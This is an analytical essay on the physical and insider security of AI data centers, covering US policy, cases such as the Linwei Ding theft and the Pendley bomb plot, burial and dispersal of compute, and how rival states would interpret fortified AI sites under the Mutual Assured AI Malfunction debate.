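In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration wrote that data centers running AI on the government's most sensitive data must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors." Taken literally, that would include attacks by bombers. But the steps the plan recommended were new technical standards and wider use of classified computing, and its passages on securing data centers do not mention burial. It also asked the Defense Department and other agencies to help commercial laboratories guard against hackers and insiders.

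The standards were still at an early stage a year later. For a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on SL5, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from its own AI center. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), NIST's first draft analysis of threats and security gaps at AI data centers, came out within days and starts from experience with scientific supercomputers. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley expected that the final text might become part of federal purchasing requirements. The data center security industry is no further along on physical protection. In July the Security Industry Association (2026) released principles as the basis for detailed guidance later.

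For now, owners mostly decide for themselves how to protect their sites. At the end of April, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that the administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for data centers. A federal study of how a data center failure could spread to hospitals and other services had stopped because of a partial government shutdown.

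The US Army has gone further than other agencies in bringing large data centers inside a guarded perimeter. In March 2026 it chose two companies to negotiate leases for commercial data centers on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. In the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), officials cited computing power for soldiers, jobs and resilience as reasons, but did not mention hardening. The companies would pay for everything, and the Army expected the Fort Bliss data center to begin operating in fiscal year 2027.

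After Iran's attacks in the Gulf, others began to discuss keeping data centers running as well as keeping their secrets. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, called "continuity of compute" a national security priority because government functions increasingly depend on AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the attacks would influence how companies design and build data centers, perhaps differently by location, according to Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*. He also asked for stronger international rules to protect civilian infrastructure. Keeping services running is a much better reason for concrete than preventing theft, because a bomb can interrupt a service but can't copy a file.

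Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College made the fullest military argument that June, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. They called data centers "key terrain," meaning ground that gives a marked advantage to whoever holds it. Companies are concentrating enormous value in a handful of fixed sites. *Data Center Warfare* gives examples including an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a proposed 40,000-acre site in Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9-gigawatt power station. Vogt and Kollars wrote that planners would have to consider sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, and they expected terrorists to see data centers as symbols of the West.

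Vogt and Kollars did not propose burying data centers. They thought that sites inside the United States or China had some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks" because they lie within national borders. They worried more about sites closer to a possible war, such as those in southern Taiwan, where Chinese forces might want to seize new AI data centers and keep them working. Burial would offer limited protection against capture by ground troops.

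No American AI laboratory or federal agency appears to have announced that it will put a frontier AI data center underground. Jones reported in March 2026 that some companies had recently begun building data centers in bunkers, but that few in the industry were doing so. The underground AI projects that have been publicized come from companies with something to sell:

- **Traysar and Armada** want to bury small AI computing units quickly for the American military. Traysar has shown a truck-mounted drilling platform for the job, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026).
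- **The Renaissance System** is offering a design for up to 1,000 megawatts of computing on 30 acres, with no connection to the grid or the municipal water supply. It hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in 2027, as Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reported.

Renaissance sells its design mainly on long-term cost and easier permits, since an underground site is quieter and less visible to neighbors. The permit argument is plausible because states and towns have begun to impose moratoriums on new data centers. If someone builds such a site, people abroad may see American AI going underground, even though the owner mainly wanted local approval.

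### Thefts of AI secrets

The best-documented theft happened at Google. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former software engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing data centers while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so he would seem to be at work. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

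AI companies have also lost technology through hacking and careless sharing. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the message board 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers access to them.

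None of these cases involved a state copying the weights of a closed frontier model. There is a good argument that a state will try to, given the value of the weights and state hackers' record against other targets. In 2024 Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that AI models would have significant national security importance within two years. About a year later, the Trump administration was planning data centers for intelligence work.

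Burying the servers under rock would not have prevented any of these thefts, which happened through an employee, a chat system and an authorized download. Better vetting and monitoring might have stopped Ding, and the badge trick is a clear reason to use biometric locks.

### Plots and violence

The clearest plot against an American data center was Seth Aaron Pendley's. In January 2021, the 28-year-old Texan told a confidential source that he planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and provoke a reaction that would turn Americans against what he considered a dictatorship. He drew a map of the target and planned how to disguise his car.

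The source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as a supplier of explosives. On 8 April Pendley collected what he thought were bombs, learned how to arm them and loaded them into his car, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. Although he never had a working bomb and destroying one data center would not have taken down most of the internet, he had chosen a building and was willing to drive explosives to it.

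A few months earlier, on Christmas morning 2020, a man blew up a motor home outside an AT&T building in Nashville. The explosion disrupted telephone service, including some emergency lines, in several states. The FBI did not find a terrorist motive, but the attack showed how much damage a single vehicle bomb could do to a communications hub.

Recent evidence is more mixed, and most of it shows anxiety rather than violence. The one violent act in it was a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. The FBI has increased its contact with data center owners, and a security contractor told Bloomberg of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named people, inside or outside the organization, as the biggest security risk.

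Federal and local agencies have also begun writing about "anti-technology extremists." WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of their unpublished reports, according to a passage reprinted in Armageddon Prose's *DHS Conjures New Domestic Terror Spectre*, a hostile commentary. In one report, a New York counterterrorism bureau warned that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to protests and then violence. WIRED thought the category worryingly broad, and it could lead agencies to group ordinary opponents of a building project with Pendley. A government that exaggerated this threat to justify fortifying AI sites would weaken its own case.

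### Matching the reason to the measure

American data center owners have mostly chosen protections that match the threats they describe. John Bekisz, who advises data center companies at the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that the industry has long prepared for car bombs and smuggled explosives, while missile defense "has not been the top priority." Companies install blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, fences and vehicle barriers, and some patrol with drones and robots.

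The table sets out how well each kind of attacker accounts for each measure.

| Measure | Thieves and spies | Terrorists and saboteurs | Missiles and bombers of a capable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting, badges, locked rooms | Strong reason | Strong reason | Almost none |
| Isolated network, limits on outgoing data | Strong reason | Some, against remote sabotage | Almost none |
| Shielding against stray signals | Strong reason, against state spies | None | None |
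| Fences and armed guards | Some reason | Strong reason | Little, except against commandos |
| Vehicle barriers, distance, blast walls | Little | Strong reason | Little, except against near misses |
| Nets, jamming, concrete roofs | None | Strong reason | Some, against drones and light weapons |
| Interceptor missiles | None | Weak reason | Strong reason |
| Tens of meters of rock | Almost none | Almost none | Strong reason |
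| Secret location | Some reason | Some reason | Weak for a very large site |
| Dispersal and spare sites | Adds to the risk if each site holds the weights | Some reason | Strong reason |

Distance is the cheapest defense against a truck bomb, and there is a rule of thumb for how much of it an owner needs:

safe distance = a constant × (weight of explosive)^(1/3)

The constant depends on how strong the building is. The required distance grows with the cube root of the bomb's weight, so a bomb eight times as heavy requires only twice the distance. If the land at Fort Bliss were a square, its center would be nearly 1.2 kilometers from the fence, a generous margin against any bomb that fits in a truck. An owner with that much land doesn't need to build inside a mountain to protect against an attacker like Pendley.

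Building in deep rock gives some protection against thieves and saboteurs. A tunnel has few entrances, so a small number of guards can watch them all, and nobody can cut through the back wall. But a windowless concrete building with two doors protects nearly as well for less money. A builder concerned only about theft would do better to spend the difference on vetting, monitoring and an isolated network.

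An observer who sees deep digging should therefore doubt that theft or terrorism is the whole explanation. As an invented example, suppose the observer first thinks an owner is four times as likely to fear only thieves and terrorists as to fear a state's bombers too. Suppose also that 1 percent of owners of the first kind would dig 80 meters down, compared with 40 percent of the second kind. Seeing a tunnel that deep shifts the odds from 4:1 to 1:10, leaving about a 9 percent chance that the owner fears only thieves and terrorists. This estimate concerns whom the owner fears, and doesn't show whether the owner is planning something aggressive.

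An old bunker is an exception, because somebody else chose its depth. The Swedish company Bahnhof runs a data center about 30 meters below Stockholm in the Pionen bunker, one of several commercial "data bunkers" that the trade newsletter Data Center Richness describes. If an American laboratory rented a disused missile site, an observer could infer much less from its depth than if the laboratory had paid for the digging.

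### Measures that fit more than one reason

Secret locations make an attack harder for anyone. A domestic plotter has to find the building first, though Pendley found his target. A state with satellites can hardly miss a gigawatt campus with its own substations, so secrecy protects a site of that size mostly against amateurs. It does more for a small military computing hall, which the builder may well be hiding from other governments.

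**Dispersal** distinguishes the two reasons more clearly than any other mixed measure. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread data centers out geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. Spreading them out helps protect against bombs but makes theft harder to prevent, since every extra site with a copy of the weights needs its own guards, vetted staff and isolated network. This is part of why the SL5 standard keeps each enclave within one facility. A company that cited theft while sending copies of its best model to ten locations would be acting against its stated reason, though it might have good commercial grounds, such as serving customers faster.

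A spare training site raises the same question but costs more. Iran described Fordow as a place where enrichment could continue if someone attacked Natanz. An American laboratory could say the same of a second campus, and could also cite fires, storms and power failures as reasons to have one. The size of the reserve is a better clue to its purpose than the stated reasons. Ordinary accidents justify backing up the data and renting some spare capacity, but only the prospect of losing a whole campus justifies leaving a second one idle.

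Military guards make sense against armed intruders, and a base already has them, but they also make it harder to tell a civilian site from a military one, as they did at Fordow. Fort Bliss is the headquarters of the Army's 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command. The Army has not suggested that the command will defend the data center, and says it chose the land because it was underused. If the Army later put interceptors around the site, the risk of theft would not explain them, and the risk of terrorism would explain them only weakly.

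Deterrence can protect data centers without any construction. After the strikes in the Gulf, *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an analysis on the website of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called for an American policy to deter attacks on data centers. A threat of retaliation might restrain a government, but it would not have deterred Pendley, because he wanted a reaction.

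### Drones and the line between terrorists and states

Cheap drones make these distinctions less clear. A fence, a long approach road and a heavy gate keep explosives away from a building if the attacker has to drive them there, but a drone can fly over all three. The Shahed drones that hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE carry about 50 kilograms of explosive, much less than a truck can, but they deliver it to the roof. The Houthis in Yemen, who are not a recognized government, have used similar weapons for years.

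In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged five Americans over an alleged plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with snipers and explosive drones. One suspect claimed to have built a working drone and was assembling more explosive payloads, according to Fox 5 DC's *5 accused in alleged drone and sniper plot*. Another allegedly wanted five teams, each with a sniper, a lookout and a drone pilot. These are only accusations, and the alleged target was a crowd rather than a data center, but a data center owner in Virginia could now reasonably cite terrorism as a reason to build a roof that would have looked excessive in 2021.

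States have also adopted methods that resemble terrorism. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers on airfields thousands of kilometers from the front. An enemy could try the same against a data center campus in Texas, so national borders may offer less protection than Vogt and Kollars suggest. The analyst Sam Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common and to spread beyond the Middle East, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

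These examples show that outsiders can no longer tell from nets, jamming equipment or a thick roof whether a site's owner fears extremists or a foreign army. The American government could believably say that a few meters of concrete were meant to stop terrorists, even if it privately had China in mind.

Guarding against theft and terrorism doesn't require building anywhere near as deep as Fordow. No terrorist group has a bomb like the GBU-57 or an aircraft that can carry one. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg that data centers can do very little to protect themselves "from a bomb being dropped by an F-16." Building under a mountain could protect them, but an owner would need to do that only to withstand aerial bombing.

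The United States has been open about why it put the Cheyenne Mountain command center inside granite in Colorado, where it has operated since 1967. It wanted the center's computers and communications to survive a Soviet nuclear strike. If it buried AI data centers that deep, the believable reason would again be attack by a powerful state, most likely China or Russia. Citing terrorists would be less convincing than Iran's explanation for Fordow, because Iran at least named a threat that could explain the depth.

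Burying a whole American campus would be impractical because a site of several gigawatts produces far more heat than operators could easily remove from a cavern. Officials who wanted deep protection would have to limit it to a small part of the system, perhaps a hall for military models or a vault for the weights. A vault could have a legitimate purpose, since a laboratory might want one copy of its best model to survive a war, but a second copy in another state would serve that purpose almost as well.

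### Protection of AI sites in China

China's published rules, like American standards, deal mainly with hackers and insiders. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, operators of critical information infrastructure must set up a dedicated security team and run background checks on the team's head and on staff in key posts. The regulations cover networks whose failure could seriously harm national security or the economy. That definition is broad enough to include large AI data centers, though the regulations do not name them.

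The Chinese government has also moved computing inland. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a program called "East Data, West Computing," several of them in western provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou. Officials cited cheap renewable electricity, available land and regional development. The west does have more spare power, so these economic reasons are credible, but the program also puts many servers farther from the coast, where an attack by sea or air would probably begin.

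In 2018 Tencent opened the first part of a data center in tunnels inside a hill in Guizhou, a mountainous Chinese province with a mild climate. Accounts at the time emphasized natural cooling and low electricity use as well as security, which shows that a company can have everyday reasons to use tunnels. Tencent planned the site for storage and cloud services, before anyone was training models on today's scale, so it is weak evidence about how China would protect a frontier AI site. To judge whether Tencent also planned for bombing, an outsider would need to know how much rock lies above the halls and whether the air intakes and power lines are protected.

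## How a rival would read a fortified AI site

If the owner of a frontier data center buried it in deep rock, the owner's reason would make little difference to how rival governments responded, according to the best-known account of their thinking.

That account comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

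### Why MAIM needs exposed data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even learn to disarm other nuclear powers. Its rivals would not rely on a promise of good behavior. The danger would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help, because a lead of a few months, tolerable at today's pace, could then become too large to close.

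Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt at an AI monopoly before it succeeds. Rivals could start with spying and with covert tampering that spoils training runs, go on to cyberattacks on cooling or power, and finally bomb the data center. If every state knows that the others would do this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly, but the threat works only while the others can still attack the data centers.

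Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, but MAIM relies on preemptive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program rather than to a nuclear standoff. The comparison is fair, though sabotage did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60 percent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a state could avoid sabotage by building underground. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, money that could have bought chips. Cooling it and replacing its chips with better ones would be hard. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage it, and a rival could attack during the years of construction. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja still thought frontier data centers were too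 large and too hot to put underground easily. Cooling a gigawatt data center in a cavern would take about as much water as flows in a small river, which supports their view for whole campuses but not for a small hall that holds one military system.

### Siting, inspection and a promise not to fortify

MAIM began as a prediction, and its authors deny that they are calling for attacks on data centers. But they also want governments to preserve the situation they predict. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* distinguished, more clearly than the paper had, between the prediction that large AI projects are open to sabotage and the recommendation that states keep them that way, even if technology later allows smaller, more scattered or better protected projects.

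Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. States could reach similar "formal understandings" not to fortify AI data centers.

The proposal also calls for large data centers to be far from cities, so that a strike would not kill people nearby. This is humane, but it also makes a strike easier to order and the threat of one more believable, which an owner may not want. An outsider could not tell from the location alone whether the owner had accepted this reasoning, since China's inland computing hubs fit the proposal and are also harder to attack from the sea.

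Inspections would let a rival distinguish a project aimed at dominance from a data center used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, by examining code on site and reporting only whether the project kept to agreed limits. That might avoid part of the difficulty at Pickaxe Mountain, where a human inspector would learn the position of the halls and air shafts. An AI inspector confined to the computers would not need to see them. No government has yet accepted such an inspection, and both the owner and its rival would have to trust the software.

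On this view a tunnel is alarming whatever its purpose, because it removes the means other states hope to use to stop a bid for dominance. The same reasoning applies to some protections that look harmless. The commenter who defended MAIM suggested that stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage, because the theft narrows the gap between states. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. If so, the isolated networks and limits on outgoing data that protect American weights also weaken one of Russia's reasons not to start such a war.

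*Superintelligence Strategy* still recommends that developers guard model weights, because terrorists could misuse them. Security good enough to stop a terrorist but not a major intelligence agency would serve both aims. But no company would knowingly settle for that, and a government could hardly ask it to.

### Would sabotage work?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that rivals have as much power to stop an AI project as MAIM assumes. Nuclear weapons deter because a retaliatory strike would almost certainly arrive and do terrible damage. Sabotage might fail, and the victim could rebuild the data center or move the training elsewhere. They also mention hardened underground sites as a way for a determined military program to survive.

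They also question whether anyone would carry out the threat. The 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile attack on an American data center would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney added that people saw training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Iran and Ukraine have since attacked data centers, so that taboo has weakened, at least in wartime.

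Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change once governments understand a danger, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining the threshold, and nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on protection instead of research.

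Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a more practical objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead describe the target as a few enormous data centers full of expensive hardware and a chip supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. A state would need to hit only the campus hosting a training run to interrupt it, but to end another country's AI development it would have to hit nearly everything and keep doing so while that country rebuilt.

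If the doubters are right that a rival could not stop an AI project anyway, fortification should alarm the rival less, because it loses little when the project moves underground. MAIM's supporters have more reason to object to a tunnel, because they think an exposed data center is easy to disable. But a rival acts on its own estimate of its chances, so a general who wrongly believes that one raid would work may still be desperate to carry it out before the tunnel opens.

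### The case for protecting AI sites

Several RAND researchers argue for nearly the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that each make an attack unlikely to succeed by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of its AI system, actively defending them and keeping spare capacity. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on forces that could survive a first strike, so that neither side could gain by attacking first.

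Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can get through the arrival of very advanced AI without disaster, whoever develops it first.

As in computer security, defenders can't make an AI site impenetrable, but they can make an attack more trouble than it is worth. Copying a finished model's weights to several places is an inexpensive way to do this, so an attacker would gain more by striking before training finished.

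American analysts once made a similar case for hardened Soviet missile silos, but an AI data center might produce a weapon nobody has yet. Mazarr can set this difference aside because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that would let one state dominate. If he is right, a buried data center protects only one of many steps, and a rival has time to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear a sudden jump, in which case a buried data center might protect the decisive step. The disagreement over hardening is therefore largely about how fast AI will improve, and studying how the sites are built cannot settle it.

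Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programs but also to conceal parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other, and the assurances in his plan would be harder to check. Hardening a declared site therefore fits his purpose better than hiding one.

### What a tunnel would add to a rival's suspicion

An invented example shows how much the owner's circumstances matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is preparing a bid for dominance. It also thinks that such a state would have an 80 percent chance of burying its main AI site, and a peaceful one a 40 percent chance. If the rival sees the state dig, the same arithmetic as for a buried enrichment plant raises its estimate to 33 percent.

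The table keeps the first two assumptions and changes only how often a peaceful owner would bury its site in response to different dangers.

| Circumstances | Peaceful owner buries its site | Rival's estimate if it sees a buried site | Rival's estimate if it sees an open site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some danger of attack | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Real attacks on data centers | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| Theft is the only threat | 5% | 80% | 5% |

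All these numbers are invented, but the last column shows that leaving a site exposed reassures a rival, which people arguing about tunnels tend to overlook. In the first row, exposure cuts the estimate from 20 percent to 8. An open site still reassures a little when real attacks are common.

The middle row is awkward for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its AI development and ignores demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state under a standing threat of sabotage has a good defensive reason to harden. Once governments adopt MAIM as a doctrine, peaceful owners build underground more often, so observers can infer less about an owner's plans from a tunnel. Rivals who threaten sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance could then mistake the defenses they prompted for such a bid.

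Refusing inspectors is some evidence that a state is bidding for dominance. In the middle row, a rival's estimate of that probability starts at 22 percent. If a state bidding for dominance would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time and a peaceful state 40 percent of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to 39 percent. If peaceful states would refuse 80 percent of the time because they feared that inspectors would pass the layout to bombers, it would rise only to 24 percent. Neither figure comes close to confirming a bid for dominance. Letting inspectors in would do much more to change a rival's mind, since under the first set of assumptions the estimate would fall to about 5 percent.

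An agreement not to fortify would make tunneling stronger evidence of hostile intent, because a peaceful state that had signed would seldom break it. Digging would then look much more like the bottom row of the table. This is a better argument for the understandings proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* than the idea that everyone can already recognize fortification as hostile. But it holds only if the signatories feel safe enough from attack to keep their promise, and MAIM calls for them to stay vulnerable to attack.

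### When a strike is about to become impossible

A rival may believe most of what the owner says and still attack. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and money, so there should usually be a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they miss it is that governments know things their rivals don't and have reasons to bluff. A rival therefore has little reason to trust a builder's assurances about a tunnel.

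In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state that is about to become much stronger can offer generous terms today but cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if it does not expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

Burying an AI site can shift power in this way even if the AI itself does not improve. Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity" applied the same reasoning to Fordow. Take a rival that has to choose between striking a site now and waiting to learn whether a bid for dominance is real. In arbitrary units, a successful bid would cost the rival 100 and a strike would cost it 10, including the retaliation it expected. A strike now would work 90 times in 100. If *r* is the rival's estimate that a bid is coming, the expected costs are:

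strike now = 10 + *r* × 100 × 0.1

wait = *r* × (10 + 100 × chance that a later strike fails)

The second line assumes that the rival will learn in time whether the bid is real and strike only if it is. At a 22 percent chance of a real bid, the estimate for a buried site when real attacks are common, the rival's expected loss from striking now is 12.2. If the site will stay exposed, the expected loss from waiting is only 4.4, so the rival waits. If burial will soon cut a strike's chance of success to 20 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 19.8, so the rival attacks even though it still thinks the owner is probably peaceful.

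The next table shows how suspicious the rival must be before an immediate strike looks better than waiting. The cost of 40 represents an attack on a well-armed opponent. In the calculation, the rival can accept the loss if a later strike would cost more than it was worth.

| Cost of a strike | Later strike works 90% of the time | Later strike works 60% of the time | Later strike works 20% of the time |
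|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never strikes early | Above 25% | Above 12.5% |
| 40 | Never strikes early | Above 57% | Above 44% |

If a rival would lose 10 by striking and burial leaves the strike a 20 percent chance of working, an honest explanation would have to bring the rival's estimate below 12.5 percent to make a strike unjustified. The explanation could easily lower the estimate only from 33 percent to 22, which would still justify a strike. If the rival would lose 40, neither estimate is high enough to justify one. A nuclear-armed state can therefore fortify more safely than Iran could, because a rival would lose more by striking it, whether or not its explanation is honest.

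The middle column matters for data centers because some of their equipment has to stay above ground. A rival that could still cut the power lines and wreck the cooling towers would keep much of its ability to interrupt the work, and at 22 percent it would wait. But cutting the power delays a project without destroying the chips, so the rival might not count it as a full substitute for a raid. An owner who wanted to stay safe without causing a panic could deliberately leave some of that equipment exposed, protecting the staff and the most expensive machines while remaining partly vulnerable, as MAIM recommends.

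A fortified site is most vulnerable during construction, when a rival has seen the digging but can still hit the halls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an underground data center to take several years longer to build than an ordinary one. An owner that started digging before anyone feared its AI would run less risk than one that started in the middle of a race.

Preventive attacks have been rarer than this reasoning might suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Bertrand Russell's argument, after the Second World War, for threatening atomic war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and it also cites American plans to attack China's nuclear program. The United States neither made that threat nor carried out those plans. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about acting together against China's program, but he showed no interest. In September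 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. American leaders, like Barak later, saw their opportunity disappearing, but they judged that an attack would be worse than a Chinese bomb.

### How little a rival can see

The calculation above gave the rival one great advantage, since it assumed that the rival would recognize a bid in time. In practice it might not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in the magazine that Hendrycks edits, lists four obstacles:

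- **Poor indicators.** Chips, computing power and data centers are visible, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts.
- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad understood what had happened.
- **Scattered work.** The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models, many with several sites.
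- **Spying.** The espionage that shows how far a rival has come can also steal what the rival has learned, so the other side may treat it as an attack.

The essay also describes a false alarm in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could misread a tunnel the same way. Kumchang-ri showed how easily visible signs of digging can override doubts about what is inside. Satellites can photograph an excavation but not a new training method, so a government that is short of evidence may give the excavation too much weight.

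Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr, who quotes the passage in his later essay, thinks intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

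With the same invented numbers, suppose a strike means a loss of 10 for the rival and the site stays exposed, but the rival expects to notice a real bid only half the time. The expected loss from waiting is then 60 × *r* instead of 20 × *r*, and the rival does better to strike at any estimate above 20 percent, even though nobody has dug anything. Poor visibility can therefore be as dangerous as burial. A builder who buries a site and also hides its purpose worsens the rival's position in two ways, and can undo the harm from secrecy by explaining what the site is for and letting someone check.

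Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states will have a poor view of each other's AI work, but they think this raises the risk of war in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years, rather than days, to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments toward inspections they would otherwise never accept. Iran's behavior gives some reason to doubt this. It accepted extra monitoring in the 2015 deal while under sanctions, in return for relief from them, but after the 2025 bombing it shut inspectors out of the damaged sites.

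### The dispute over Soviet shelters

Neither Iran nor North Korea could threaten the United States with destruction when outsiders first argued about their tunnels. The American argument over Soviet civil defense in the 1970s is the best comparison for a case between equals. The Soviet Union was building blast shelters for officials and key workers and planning to evacuate its cities in a crisis. Nobody in Washington doubted that the Soviets had reason to fear a nuclear attack, since the United States had thousands of warheads aimed at them.

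Some Americans nevertheless thought the shelters were ominous. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B, a group of outside experts whom the director of central intelligence had invited in 1976 to challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategy. The next year, in a *Commentary* article titled *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, he argued that Soviet leaders did not accept the American idea that nuclear war could have no winner, and he cited civil defense as part of the evidence. He thought a country that had lost tens of millions of people to wars, famine and purges would define unacceptable damage differently from the United States.

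T. K. Jones, an engineer at Boeing, made the practical part of the case. Boeing had tested packing earth around factory machines to protect them from blast. Jones claimed that with evacuation and simple shelters the Soviet Union could save nearly all its people, and that its industry could recover within two to four years. If he was right, the United States could no longer hold the Soviet population hostage, and deterrence had become one-sided.

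The Central Intelligence Agency took the program seriously in its own assessment, *Soviet Civil Defense*, published in July 1978. More than 100,000 people worked on the program full time, and hardened command posts had room for about 110,000 leaders. But blast shelters could hold only about 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. The agency expected well over 100 million casualties if the Soviet Union had a few hours' warning or less. Several days of evacuation could cut that number by more than half, but even with a week or more to prepare, casualties would be in the tens of millions.

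The agency concluded that Soviet leaders probably believed the program would improve their chances of surviving a war, but could have no confidence in how well it would work. It did not think the shelters would make them more willing to risk a nuclear attack.

Both sides in the dispute were looking at much the same shelters, but they disagreed about how many people the shelters would save and what Soviet leaders would dare to do with that protection. Analysts could estimate only the first. The agency had the stronger case there, because Jones's plan depended on moving tens of millions of people out of the cities in time and keeping them fed, and an American president who saw the evacuation begin would have had warning of his own. The agency's judgment about Soviet leaders also looks sound in hindsight, though Soviet restraint in later crises does not prove that the shelters played no part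 in Soviet thinking.

American governments responded with programs of their own, and nobody proposed to bomb the Soviet shelters. President Carter issued a directive on civil defense in September 1978, partly to keep the Soviet Union from using an evacuation to put pressure on the United States. In 1982 the Reagan administration, which brought Jones into the Pentagon, asked for $4.2 billion over seven years to plan the evacuation of American cities, and Congress refused to pay for most of it.

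The United States could show this restraint because the shelters did little to reduce its power to strike. Its missiles could still have destroyed Soviet cities and industry, even if the people in the bunkers survived. A finished underground AI site might reduce a rival's power to strike much more if it held the only copy of a decisive system, and much less if several comparable systems existed.

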